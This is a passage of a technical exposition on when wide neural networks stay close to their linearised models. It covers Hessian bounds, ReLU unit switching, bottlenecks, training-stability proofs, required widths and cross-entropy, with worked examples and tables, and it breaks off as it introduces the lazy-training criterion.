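The Hessian of the squared-error loss on one example is GᵀG + eH, where e is the current error. The term GᵀG remains when H vanishes, because the squared error of a linear model is quadratic in the weights.

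Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, use the model's Hessian to explain when the kernel stays constant. The gradient changes by at most εR within the ball, and the kernel is an inner product of two gradients, so

|Θ(x, x′) at θ − Θ(x, x′) at θ₀| ≤ εR (|G(x)| at θ₀ + |G(x′)| at θ).

If the gradients are of order 1, the kernel changes by at most order εR. This bound is a property of the model, so it holds for any loss and any training algorithm that keeps the weights in the ball.

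They also show that a model has an exactly constant kernel if and only if it is linear in its weights. A linear model has a constant gradient, so its kernel is constant. Conversely, if the kernel is constant, the gradient has the same length c at every point. Along a path that follows the gradient uphill, the output rises by c per unit of distance travelled. It can't rise by more than c per unit of straight-line distance, so the path must be straight. The points with equal output therefore form parallel planes, and the function is linear.

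A constant kernel implies that a function is linear in its weights only if the kernel is constant on the whole parameter space. For example, the gradient of f(w) = |w| has length 1 everywhere except at the origin, so the kernel is constant in any ball that avoids the origin, although f isn't linear. A small Hessian in a ball is still enough to make the kernel nearly constant there.

### One hidden layer

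Liu and colleagues first consider a network with a scalar input x, trainable first-layer weights wⱼ drawn from a standard Gaussian, and fixed output weights aⱼ = ±1:

f = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼx).

Its first derivatives are

∂f/∂wⱼ = (1/√n) aⱼφ′(wⱼx) x.

The squared length of the gradient is x² times the average of φ′(wⱼx)² over the n weights wⱼ. In a wide network this average is close to its expectation, so the length of the gradient is of order 1.

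Each weight appears in only one term of the sum, so the second derivative with respect to two different weights is zero. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries

Hⱼⱼ = (1/√n) aⱼφ″(wⱼx) x².

The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value. Therefore

‖H‖ ≤ x² max|φ″| / √n.

The gradient and the Hessian both have entries of order 1/√n, but the gradient's norm is the square root of the sum of its n squared entries, while the Hessian's norm is its largest entry in absolute value.

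For tanh, max|φ″| is 4√3/9, about 0.77. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) lists this constant along with those for other activation functions: 0.10 for the sigmoid, 0.25 for a smoothed ReLU and 0.80 for GELU. With |x| = 1, the gradient of the tanh network has a length of about 0.68. If the weights move a distance of 1, the bounds are:

| Width n | Hessian norm | Second-order term | Relative change of the kernel |
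|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.077 | 0.038 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0.0038 | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00077 | 0.00038 | 0.23% |

At width 10,000, the first-order term can change the output by up to 0.68, and the second-order term by less than 0.004.

These bounds allow for movement in the worst direction. A gradient step does less damage. To first order it changes the kernel in proportion to

GHGᵀ = (x⁴/n^(3/2)) Σⱼ aⱼφ′(wⱼx)²φ″(wⱼx).

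The random signs aⱼ make this sum of n terms typically of order √n, so the whole expression is of order 1/n.

### How far the weights move

Whether the weights barely change during training depends on how the change is measured. In the network above, each weight has a gradient of order 1/√n and moves by about that much, but the n weights together move a Euclidean distance of order 1. Small weight changes are a common explanation for the linearised regime, and *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* gives a version of this explanation with an error bound proportional to the squared distance from initialisation.

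Width can't reduce this distance to zero, because the network has to fit the labels. If θ* is a set of weights that fits the label y, then

|θ* − θ₀| ≥ |y − f(θ₀)| / max|G|.

In the tanh network, the gradient has length 0.68, so the weights have to move a distance of about 1.5 to remove an initial error of 1. At width 10,000, that is about 0.015 per weight, compared with a typical initial size of 1. The second-order term is still below 0.01 after this movement.

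In deeper networks, a weight between two hidden layers has a gradient of order 1/n and moves by about that much. Such a layer has n² weights, so the total distance is again of order 1. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, prove that the distance stays bounded throughout training, even if the loss penalizes moving away from the initial weights. In their proof, the parameter Jacobian changes by at most order (log n)ᶜ/√n per unit of distance, where c is a constant.

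The Taylor error depends on both the curvature and the squared distance. Greater width leaves the distance at order 1 and reduces the curvature. (A large output scale can instead make a short movement sufficient, which is a separate mechanism.)

The small movement of individual weights still matters because it keeps each hidden unit on a nearly straight part of its activation function. For the output to be nearly linear as well, the small changes in many units must not add up to a large change in the input of another nonlinear function.

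### Several hidden layers

With more layers, a movement of the weights produces curvature in two ways. One is the curvature of the activation functions. Suppose that a unit-length change of the weights shifts the preactivation hᵢ of unit i by δhᵢ, to first order, and let bᵢ be the derivative of the output with respect to that unit's activation. One layer then contributes a second-order change proportional to

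Σᵢ bᵢφ″(hᵢ)(δhᵢ)² ≤ max|bᵢ| · max|φ″| · Σᵢ(δhᵢ)².

In a wide network, the last sum is of order 1, so the layer contributes curvature in proportion to the largest entry of the gradient b.

The other source of nonlinearity is the product of weights in different layers, which makes a deep network nonlinear in its weights even without activation functions. If the weights of one layer change by δW and the activations below them change by δα, the product of these changes adds (σ/√n) δW δα to the preactivations. Both changes have size at most of order 1, so this term is at most of order 1/√n.

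The kernel instead depends on the Euclidean length of the layer gradients, as we saw from the sum over layers at initialisation. A vector with n entries of size 1/√n has length 1, but its largest entry is 1/√n. Liu and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the gradients of all hidden layers have this form at initialisation and within any ball of fixed radius around it. For a smooth activation function and fixed depth, the Hessian norm in the ball is then of order 1/√n, also up to logarithmic factors. If the hidden widths differ, the smallest one determines the bound.

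The result also covers convolutional and residual networks. In a convolutional network, the width is the number of channels, and the image size stays fixed.

The logarithmic factors can be very large at realistic widths. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (2022) states them explicitly. For a fully connected network with L hidden layers, the bound is a constant times

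(log n + R)^((L+1)²) / √n.

With two hidden layers, a million units per layer and R = 1, this expression is about 3 × 10⁷. The theorem implies that the curvature vanishes in the limit, but we can learn little from it about the curvature of a network of practical size.

### ReLU networks

The argument so far requires a second derivative, but ReLU has none at zero, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. For a single ReLU unit and a set of N inputs, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) describes the predictions as a piecewise linear function of the weights, with pieces that meet at N hyperplanes, one for each input. The unit switches on or off for an input when the weights cross that input's hyperplane. The ordinary Hessian of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights is therefore zero for almost all weights, but the kernel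 can still change when the weights cross a hyperplane.

*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) shows how these crossings act as curvature. When preactivations are random with density p, the second derivative of ReLU averages to p(0). For standard Gaussian preactivations, p(0) is 0.4, so a small shift δ produces an average second-order change of about 0.2δ² per unit.

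Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, control the kernel by counting the units that switch. In their network with one hidden layer, the output weights are again fixed at ±1, and the inputs have length 1. The kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (x·x′/n) × (number of units active for both x and x′).

The weights affect the kernel only through this count. If a unit's weight vector moves by at most r, its preactivation at x also moves by at most r. The unit can therefore switch only if its initial preactivation was between −r and r. A standard Gaussian preactivation falls in this range with probability at most 0.8r. During training r is of order 1/√n, so at most about √n of the n units switch, and the kernel changes by order 1/√n.

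We can count the units that switch off for one training example with an initial error of 1. Half of the units are active, and the kernel at that input is ½. To correct the error, each active unit must move by about 2/√n, which is 0.02 at width 10,000. Active units whose output weight has the wrong sign move towards zero, and the ones that started below 0.02, about 40 units, switch off. Inactive units receive no gradient and stay off, so the kernel falls from 0.5 to 0.496. The relative change is 0.8/√n, which is larger than the change of order 1/n that a typical gradient step causes in the smooth network. The kinks of ReLU thus make the kernel less stable, but it still becomes constant as n grows.

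If the initial weights are larger, fewer units start close to zero, so the same movement switches fewer of them. Consistent with this, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* plots the output of small ReLU networks along two random directions in weight space, and the plots look more linear when the initial weights are larger. *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (2023) extends the count to networks with trainable biases and shows that each bias also moves by only order 1/√n.

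In a deep ReLU network, a unit that switches on or off changes the signal to all later layers. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) accounts for this with an exact formula, taken from earlier work, for the difference between two networks' hidden activations. The formula is a sum over the layers whose weights differ, and it represents the units that switch with diagonal matrices whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The paper uses it to show that the outputs and the patterns of active units in wide networks change little when the weights stay near their initial values.

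### A nonlinear output

A wide network isn't nearly linear if it applies a nonlinear function ψ to its output. Let f be the wide network before this last step. The complete model ψ(f) has the kernel

ψ′(f(x)) ψ′(f(x′)) Θ(x, x′)

and the Hessian

ψ″(f) GᵀG + ψ′(f) H.

The second term vanishes as the width grows, but the first has norm |ψ″(f)| |G|², which stays of order 1. Training has to change f by a finite amount, which also changes ψ′. With a tanh output, for example, if f moves from 0 to 1, the kernel at that input falls by 82 percent at any width.

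This is also the best argument that small weight movements alone don't explain the constant kernel. The models f and ψ(f) have the same weights, which can move by the same amount in training, but only f has a nearly constant kernel.

Liu and colleagues tested this with ReLU networks of one hidden layer and widths from 30 to 1,000,000. They trained each network on 60 points on a line, divided into three classes, until the loss fell below 0.0001, with ten runs per width. With a linear output, the largest relative change in the kernel during training shrank as the width grew. The change remained large at every width with a Swish output or a softmax output, which turns the three outputs into class probabilities.

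In the softmax experiment, the linear and the nonlinear model were the same trained network. One kernel came from the outputs before the softmax and the other from the probabilities. Whether a classifier is nearly linear in its weights therefore depends on which quantity counts as its output. If the softmax is treated as part of the loss, the remaining model can be nearly linear.

Training can succeed even when the kernel changes. Liu and colleagues prove that if |ψ′| stays above a positive constant, gradient descent on the squared error still converges exponentially fast in a sufficiently wide network.

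### A narrow layer

A narrow hidden layer between wide ones has a similar effect. If it has a single unit, many small weight changes below that unit add up to a change of order 1 in its activation, and every unit in the next layer receives that change. The preactivations in the next layer then shift by order 1 instead of 1/√n, which is far enough for the curvature of the activation functions to matter.

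Liu and colleagues analyze a network that has one linear bottleneck unit with quadratic activation functions on either side. They prove that the Hessian norm stays above a positive constant as the other layers widen, with a probability that can be made close to 1 by choosing a smaller constant. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers, in which the outer two had 10,000 units and the middle one had between 3 and 1,000. Even with such wide outer layers, the kernel changed substantially when the middle layer was narrow. The change was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the middle layer's width.

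Zhu, Pandit and Belkin (2022), in *A note on Linear Bottleneck Networks and their Transition to Multilinearity*, studied what such a network becomes in place of a linear model. Without activation functions, a network with one bottleneck approaches a bilinear function: it is linear in the weights before the bottleneck if those after it stay fixed, and vice versa. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in these two groups of weights. The network is then, up to an error of order 1/√n,

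f(θ₀) + G(θ − θ₀) + Δ₁ᵀMΔ₂,

where M holds the second derivatives between the two groups at initialisation. If the bottleneck has width r, their lower bound on the norm of M is proportional to 1/√r, which fits the decrease in the ReLU experiment. Each further bottleneck adds one to the degree of the polynomial, and the total number of layers has no effect on it.

This simple form depends on the network having no activation functions. With tanh units, the part of the network after the bottleneck is a nonlinear function of the bottleneck's value, even if it is linear in its own weights. Zhu and colleagues plotted the output of networks with hidden widths 10,000, 1 and 10,000 along random directions in weight space. The linear network gave parabolas, but the tanh network gave a curve with an inflection point, so its output wasn't even quadratic in its weights.

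### Networks with arbitrary connections

Networks without regular layers can also become linear in their weights. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* covers any network whose connections form no cycles. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values of some earlier units and divides it by the square root of the number of those units. The relevant width m is the smallest number of incoming connections to any unit after the first layer. In a fully connected network, this is the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

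For fixed depth and smooth activation functions, the Hessian norm is of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors, if the largest number of incoming connections grows no faster than some power of m. The same holds for the preactivation of every hidden unit as a function of the weights below it. The proof does not cover ReLU, but the paper suggests that the result should hold for ReLU too, because smooth functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

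The paper's experiment used a three-layer DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, and removed each connection with probability ½. The network was trained with gradient descent on ten small images from two classes, at widths from 2 to 4,096. Averaged over five runs, the largest relative change in the kernel closely followed the predicted 1/√m.

A wide network stays nearly linear in its weights even if a few units have very few incoming connections, as long as other units far outnumber them. The activations of these few units may respond nonlinearly to the weights, but each unit contributes only a small part of a later unit's input. If a layer consists entirely of such units, the whole signal passes through them, and the network may no longer be nearly linear.

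## When training stays close to the linearised model

A small Hessian keeps the kernel of a wide network nearly constant only while the weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting point. Whether they stay there depends on the data, the loss and the learning rate. For squared loss, the standard proof shows that they do and bounds the gap between the network and its linearised model throughout training. Proofs for other losses require extra conditions.

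### Two training examples with a fixed kernel

Suppose first that the kernel never changes. Let X be the N training inputs, e the vector of errors f(X) − y, and Θ the N by N kernel matrix. With one output and the squared loss ½|e|², the equation for gradient descent in function space becomes

de/dt = −ηΘe, so e(t) = exp(−ηΘt) e(0).

The part of the error along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor exp(−ηλt).

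Take two examples whose kernel matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. This is the limiting kernel of the one-hidden-layer ReLU network from earlier (n₀ = 2, σ² = 2, no biases) for two inputs of length 1 about 57.5 degrees apart. The sum of the two errors has eigenvalue 3, and their difference has eigenvalue 1. If both outputs start at 0 and the targets are 1 and 0, then with τ = ηt

f(x₁) = 1 − ½(e^(−τ) + e^(−3τ))

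f(x₂) = ½(e^(−τ) − e^(−3τ)).

| τ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x₁), target 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.997 |
| f(x₂), target 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

The second output starts at its correct value, 0. Training on the first example raises it to 0.19, and it then returns slowly to 0 because the difference between the two errors decays at a third of the rate of their sum.

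For any other input x, Lee and colleagues give the solution

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) (y − f₀(X)).

The kernel between each training input and the point halfway between them is 1.63. If the output at this midpoint also starts at 0, it ends at 1.63/3 = 0.54. Its change depends only on the sum of the two training errors, so it has moved 95 percent of the way to its final value by τ = 1, when the outputs at the training inputs are not yet close to their targets.

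In discrete gradient descent, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. At η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max), here 0.5, the factors are ½ for the slow direction and −½ for the fast one. At smaller learning rates, the smallest eigenvalue determines how fast the whole error shrinks, while at larger ones, overshooting in the fast direction limits convergence.

### The stability proof

In a real network the kernel moves, so this solution is only approximate. To control the movement, Lee and colleagues combine three facts that hold with high probability in a wide network:

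- The initial error has length at most R₀, because the outputs start with a Gaussian distribution of fixed size.
- The initial kernel matrix is within λ_min/3 of its limit, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix.
- In a ball of fixed radius around the initial weights, the parameter Jacobian G(X) has norm at most C, and it changes by at most C/√n per unit of distance.

The third fact is the curvature bound for wide networks. (Lee and colleagues prove it in the standard parameterisation. Their restatement for the NTK parameterisation omits the factor 1/√n, but the conclusion needs it.)

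The proof then goes round a loop. For continuous-time training it has four steps.

1. Assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the current kernel matrix has stayed above λ_min/3.

2. The squared error then satisfies d|e|²/dt = −2ηeᵀΘe ≤ −(2/3)ηλ_min|e|², which gives |e(t)| ≤ R₀ exp(−ηλ_min t/3).

3. The weights move at speed η|Gᵀe|, which is at most ηCR₀ exp(−ηλ_min t/3). Integrating over all time bounds their total path by 3CR₀/λ_min.

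4. The kernel is a product of two Jacobians, each of norm at most C. Over this path it changes by at most 2C · (C/√n) · 3CR₀/λ_min = 6C³R₀/(λ_min√n).

If the last expression is at most λ_min/3, the smallest eigenvalue can't fall below λ_min/3, which was the assumption in step 1. This happens when

n ≥ (18C³R₀/λ_min²)².

The argument avoids circularity by considering the first time the weights reach a distance of 3CR₀/λ_min, supposing they ever do. All four steps are valid up to that time, and step 3 implies that the weights are then still strictly within that distance, because the integral up to a finite time is smaller than the integral over all time. This is a contradiction, so the weights never reach that distance.

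The gap between the network and the linearised model follows from the same estimates. Let d be the difference between their errors on the training set, and let Θ₀ and Θ_t be the kernel matrices at the start and at time t. Then

dd/dt = −ηΘ₀d − η(Θ_t − Θ₀)e.

The first term only shrinks the difference, while the second adds to it at a rate that decays exponentially along with the error, and so adds at most 18C³R₀²/(λ_min²√n) in total. The calculation is similar for a new input, because its output depends on the same errors through a kernel that has barely changed.

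### The 2019 theorem

With these steps, Lee and colleagues prove the following. Let all hidden layers have width n, and let the network use the NTK parameterisation. Fix the depth and a bounded set of distinct training inputs, and assume that λ_min > 0. Train on the summed squared loss with full-batch gradient descent and a learning rate

η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max),

or in continuous time. Then for every input x of length at most 1, with probability arbitrarily close to 1 over the initial weights, the three quantities

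sup |f_t(x) − f_t^lin(x)|, sup |θ_t − θ₀|/√n and sup ‖Θ_t − Θ₀‖

are all of order 1/√n, where f^lin is the trained linearised model and each supremum runs over the whole of training. The middle bound means that the weights move a total distance of order 1.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Squared loss | The driving force of training is the error itself, so both fall exponentially |
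| λ_min > 0 | Sets the rate of the fall and thus the length of the weights' path |
| φ has a bounded slope, and the slope is Lipschitz | Limits how fast G changes; excludes ReLU |
| Fixed depth and training data | Keeps C and R₀ independent of n |
| NTK scaling | Supplies the factor 1/√n in the change of G |
| Learning rate below the threshold | Makes every discrete step shrink the error |

The result also holds for the standard parameterisation with a learning rate proportional to 1/n. The hidden widths may differ, as long as their ratios stay fixed. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use the Hessian bound of Liu and colleagues to obtain the gap with an extra power of log n, giving (log n)ᶜ/√n for some constant c.

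The theorem also gives the distribution of predictions over random initialisations. The trained output is Gaussian in the limit because it is a linear function of the initial outputs, which are Gaussian in the limit. Its mean is Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹y. Its variance is zero at the training inputs but generally not elsewhere, because training doesn't remove all of the random initial function. This distribution is generally not a Bayesian posterior unless only the output layer is trained.

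### The experiments of 2019

Lee and colleagues also ran experiments on cases their theorem does not cover, most obviously ReLU networks. In one test, they trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 to sort 256 small photographs into two classes. The linearised model reproduced how individual outputs and weights changed during training, as well as the loss on training and test images.

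Predictions from the network's own initial kernel were more accurate than those from the limiting kernel. The authors attributed this to how the kernel's change during training and its initial random deviation from the limit scale with width n. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 handwritten digits, the change was close to order 1/n, whereas the initial deviation is of order 1/√n. At realistic widths, the initial randomness was therefore a larger source of error than the change during training.

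The test of the predicted distribution used 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of width 8,192, trained on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the formulas throughout training. The largest test used a residual convolutional network with 1,024 channels and all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Training used squared loss, momentum and batches of eight images, and the network's accuracy curves were close to those of the linearised model.

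These conditions were favourable because the learning rates were small enough for continuous time to be a good approximation, and in most tests the networks were very wide compared with the amount of data. In a separate series of tests with 32 to 4,096 training examples, the gap between the network and its linearised model grew with the size of the training set and shrank with network width.

### How wide the network must be

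The condition n ≥ (18C³R₀/λ_min²)² depends on the sample size N through both R₀ and C. R₀ bounds the norm of the initial errors on all N examples, which is of order √N. C bounds the Jacobian of all N outputs together, and in the worst case it also grows like √N. The required width is then of order N⁴/λ_min⁴. The network must also be wide enough for the initial kernel to be sufficiently accurate.

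An early bound, by Du and colleagues (2018) for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, was

n of order N⁶/(λ_min⁴ δ³),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. It comes from comparing two distances. During training, each hidden unit's weight vector moves by at most order N/(√n λ_min √δ). The kernel matrix keeps its smallest eigenvalue if this movement is below order δλ_min/N², because units that switch on or off affect all N² entries. Requiring the first distance to be smaller than the second gives the bound. For 1,000 examples, N⁶ alone is 10¹⁸.

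A more recent estimate has a much smaller power. Kim and Yang put the width needed in their setting, which includes smooth activation functions and a penalty on the input-output Jacobian, at order

N² (log N)^(12L),

and they describe N² as the standard requirement for ordinary training, up to the logarithms. This is an estimate rather than a theorem, since part of their proof establishes convergence without a rate. N² is also the width from which the bound of Terjék and González-Sánchez on the initial kernel matrix can exclude a zero eigenvalue. The logarithms are far from harmless, however. With 1,000 examples and two hidden layers, they contribute a factor of about 10²⁰.

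The smallest eigenvalue depends on how well separated the inputs are. For the ReLU kernel above, two inputs at a small angle θ (in radians) have λ_min ≈ θ/π:

| Angle between the two inputs | λ_min | 1/λ_min | 1/λ_min⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.085 | 12 | 20,000 |
| 1° | 0.0059 | 171 | 8.5 × 10⁸ |

If two nearly identical inputs have different labels, the network must learn a steep change between them, so training takes longer and the weights move further. The smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix is never larger than that of the 2×2 submatrix for any pair of examples, so a single close pair makes this eigenvalue small and weakens the bound for the whole training set.

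The distance between the closest two points depends on the input dimension. Among N random points on a sphere in three dimensions, the smallest angle between two points is typically of order 1/N. In high dimensions, random points stay far apart. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) consider 2³⁰ random points on the sphere in 128 dimensions. Their calculation implies that, with probability at least 96 percent, no two points lie within 0.72 radians (41 degrees) of each other. (They state the result for the inner product, but the proof bounds the angle.) Real data sets are less regular and often contain near-duplicates.

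All these widths are sufficient, but the proofs give no reason to think they are necessary. The networks in the 2019 experiments followed their linearised models at far smaller widths.

### A penalty on distance from the initial weights

One way to avoid the dependence on λ_min is to add ½γ|θ − θ₀|² to the squared loss, which pulls the weights back to where they started. The error then no longer falls to zero, so step 2 of the proof fails. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead follow the gradient of the whole loss. The loss has the Hessian

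GᵀG + (error times model curvature) + γI.

The first term has no negative eigenvalues, and the second vanishes as the width grows. Every eigenvalue is therefore at least γ/2 in a wide enough network, so the gradient falls exponentially and the weights move a bounded distance. The proof works even if λ_min = 0, but a smaller γ allows a longer path and requires a wider network.

The trained linearised model predicts

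f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)(Θ + γI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

which is the mean of a Gaussian process that treats the labels as noisy, with noise variance γ. In the two-example problem with γ = 1, the final outputs are 0.625 and 0.125 instead of 1 and 0.

Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead, and the proof does not apply to it. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* cites a result of Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that continuous-time training with weight decay drives the outputs of an infinitely wide network to zero.

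### Cross-entropy and hard labels

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A softmax converts the network's outputs, called logits, into probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that the kernel of these probabilities changes at any width, so the question is whether the kernel of the logits stays constant when the softmax is treated as part of the loss.

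With hard labels, which give the correct class a probability of exactly 1, it doesn't. No finite logit reaches that probability, so the loss always rewards a larger one. For a single example with two classes and one logit z, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). In the linearised model,

dz/dt = ηΘ/(1 + e^z), so z + e^z = 1 + ηΘt if z starts at 0.

The logit z is 6.9 at ηΘt = 1,000 and 13.8 at ηΘt = 1,000,000. It grows without bound, though only logarithmically in time. The weights have to move a distance of z/√Θ, so they eventually leave every ball in which the curvature bound holds.

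How soon this matters depends on the network's width. In tanh networks with four hidden layers, Lee and colleagues saw the network's logits separate from those of the linearised model late in training, and later still in wider networks. A wide enough network can still follow its linearised model over a fixed training time, but the bound for all times fails. Yu, Tian and Chen proved in 2025 that the kernel itself can diverge under cross-entropy training.

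For smooth activation functions, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* gives two sets of conditions under which the gap is of order (log n)ᶜ/√n at all times. The loss 𝒞 is treated as a function of the outputs on the training set, and the conditions on its gradient need to hold only where 𝒞 is no higher than a fixed bound on its initial value.

With a penalty ½γ|θ − θ₀|², it is enough for 𝒞 to be convex and have a bounded gradient. Cross-entropy is convex for any labels, including hard ones, and its gradient is bounded because at each example it is the difference between two probability vectors, which has length at most √2. For the single example above with Θ = 2 and γ = 0.01, the logit stops growing at 3.9, a probability of 98 percent.

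Without a penalty, the Hessian of 𝒞 must be positive definite, and constants μ and B must exist with

2μ(𝒞 − inf 𝒞) ≤ |∇𝒞|² ≤ 2B(𝒞 − inf 𝒞).

The left inequality keeps the gradient from becoming small while the loss is still far from its minimum, as the squared loss did in step 2. Cross-entropy satisfies this inequality if every class has a positive target probability, which label smoothing ensures by moving a little probability to the wrong classes. With targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the logit that minimises the loss is log 19, or about 2.9.

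Adding the same number to all logits leaves the softmax unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Fixing one logit at zero removes this eigenvalue. If no logit is fixed, the theorem holds for the logits after subtracting their mean, and therefore also for the probabilities.

The guarantee for smoothed labels is much weaker than the one with a penalty. The proof uses μ = ½exp(−𝒞₀/p), where 𝒞₀ bounds the initial loss and p is the smallest target probability. For 𝒞₀ = 1 and p = 0.05, μ is about 10⁻⁹, and the required width grows as μ shrinks.

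The experiments reflect this difference. A four-layer network was trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and its kernel was tracked at three inputs. The kernel diverged with hard labels. With label smoothing, it settled at a value clearly different from its initial one. With hard labels and γ = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even in relatively narrow networks. In a smaller problem with one input and three classes, the kernel of the logits stayed constant, but the kernel of the probabilities changed.

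### A penalty on the input-output Jacobian

Some training methods penalise the input-output Jacobian, so that small disturbances of the input change the output less. This adds derivatives of the network to the loss, and the ordinary kernel no longer describes training. Kim and Yang analyse the loss

(1/2N) Σᵢ [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ν|J(xᵢ)|²],

where ν is the strength of the penalty.

The n₀ entries of the Jacobian can be treated as further outputs with target zero. Each pair of inputs then has an (n₀ + 1) by (n₀ + 1) kernel. One entry is the usual neural tangent kernel, and the others are inner products of the parameter gradients of f and of its derivatives ∂f/∂xⱼ. At infinite width this larger kernel is deterministic, and it follows from the ordinary one by differentiation:

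Θ_{0j} = ∂Θ∞/∂x′ⱼ, Θ_{ij} = ∂²Θ∞/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ.

Kim and Yang prove that the kernel also stays nearly constant during training. The proof uses the same loop as before but needs tighter control of the weight matrices, because the loss now contains derivatives. It assumes that the activation function has Lipschitz first and second derivatives and that the smallest eigenvalue of the full N(n₀ + 1) by N(n₀ + 1) matrix is positive. If the initial outputs are also small, the trained network is close to the kernel regression solution that fits every label and has zero derivative at every training input. The penalty strength ν cancels from that solution, so in this limit it affects only the course of training.

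The eigenvalue condition is hard to satisfy. On a set of 224 forest-fire records with 11 input variables, the ordinary kernel matrix had a positive smallest eigenvalue at every depth tested, but the larger matrix had one only from a depth of 11 with GELU and 6 with erf. At a depth of 11 and widths from 64 to 8,192, the trained kernel came closer to its limit as the width grew. Even at the largest width, its distance from the limit exceeded the smallest eigenvalue, so the experiment shows the predicted trend but does not reach the range where the proof would apply.

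### Do the hidden activations stay fixed?

In this regime each hidden activation changes by only order 1/√n, and many authors conclude from this that the hidden representation stays fixed and the network learns no features. St-Arnaud and colleagues disagree, arguing that the changes across all n activations can add up to a change in the whole layer that does not shrink to zero as n grows.

Their theoretical result is about the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations at two inputs,

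⟨h_t(x), h_t(x′)⟩ = Σⱼ h_{t,j}(x) h_{t,j}(x′).

They conclude that it changes during training with probability 1, even as the width goes to infinity. This is compatible with a constant kernel. When the activations are of order 1, the sum of n terms is of order n, and changes of order 1/√n per unit alter it by order 1. The kernel contains this sum divided by n, which changes by order 1/n and so stays constant in the limit. Similarly, the layer's activation vector moves a distance of order 1, but its length is of order √n. The dispute is about whether to measure the change absolutely or relative to the layer. The usual description is correct under the relative measure, which determines whether the kernel moves.

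Their experiment trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of text8, a collection of Wikipedia text. Between widths 10,000 and 30,000, the average distance that the last hidden layer moved rose from 4.9 to 10.6, and the largest change in any single unit rose from 0.096 to 0.138. If the networks had followed the infinite-width scaling, the average distance would have stayed about the same and the largest single-unit change would have fallen. The measurements show that the layer moved, but not that individual changes vanish with width. The relative size of the movement cannot be determined without the length of the activation vector.

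St-Arnaud and colleagues also object to an earlier experiment by Yang and Hu, in which word representations from an infinitely wide network in this regime were useless for solving analogies. The representations of different words in that network were independent at initialisation, and St-Arnaud and colleagues point out that a second hidden layer with ReLU units makes them correlated. But each word is input as its own coordinate vector, so the inputs for any two words are perpendicular and all pairs of representations start with the same correlation, which gives no information about which words are related.

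### Very deep networks

The second claim of St-Arnaud and colleagues is about depth. They accept that the limiting ReLU kernel, scaled to 1 on the diagonal, tends to ¼ for any two different inputs on the sphere, and they prove that the error is of order 1/L. Ignoring the initial outputs, full training with the limiting kernel would predict

(y₁ + … + y_N)/(N + 3)

at every new input. This is the trivial output that earlier work had found at infinite depth.

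The theorem avoids this problem by letting the depth and the stopping time depend on the data. The angle between two inputs approaches 3π/l only in deep layers, and a pair that starts close together is hardly affected until l is comparable to 3π divided by its initial angle. For inputs 0.01 radians apart, that is more than 900 layers. Until then, the kernel distinguishes a new input near a training example from one far away. The theorem therefore allows depths up to the order of 1/θ, where θ is the angle between some pair of training inputs.

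Close pairs of inputs again produce small eigenvalues, but early stopping limits how much these amplify errors. After training time τ, the linearised model amplifies an error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ. This factor is at most τ and approaches 1/λ only with full training. For the pair 1 degree apart in the earlier table, the factor is 171 with full training but 19 when training stops at τ = 20. The theorem requires a stopping time much shorter than 1/λ_min.

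Under these conditions, the output is neither constant nor unstable. The bounds grow in proportion to N, so they do not show that the predictions are accurate. The theorem also takes the width to infinity before the depth, which removes the random kernel fluctuations that appear when depth is comparable to width.

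## How output scale, parameterisation and learning rate decide the regime

The proof that a wide network follows its linearised model assumes a particular output scale and parameterisation, and a small learning rate. Even a network with four hidden units can train almost linearly with a larger output scale, while a very wide network may not train linearly with another parameterisation or a larger learning rate.

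### A criterion for linearised training

Training is close to linear if the loss falls a long way before the parameter Jacobian changes much. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) turn this idea into a criterion by comparing the two changes over one gradient step. Let F be the loss and ∇F its gradient in the weights. A small step with learning rate η lowers the loss by the relative amount

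η|∇F|² / F.

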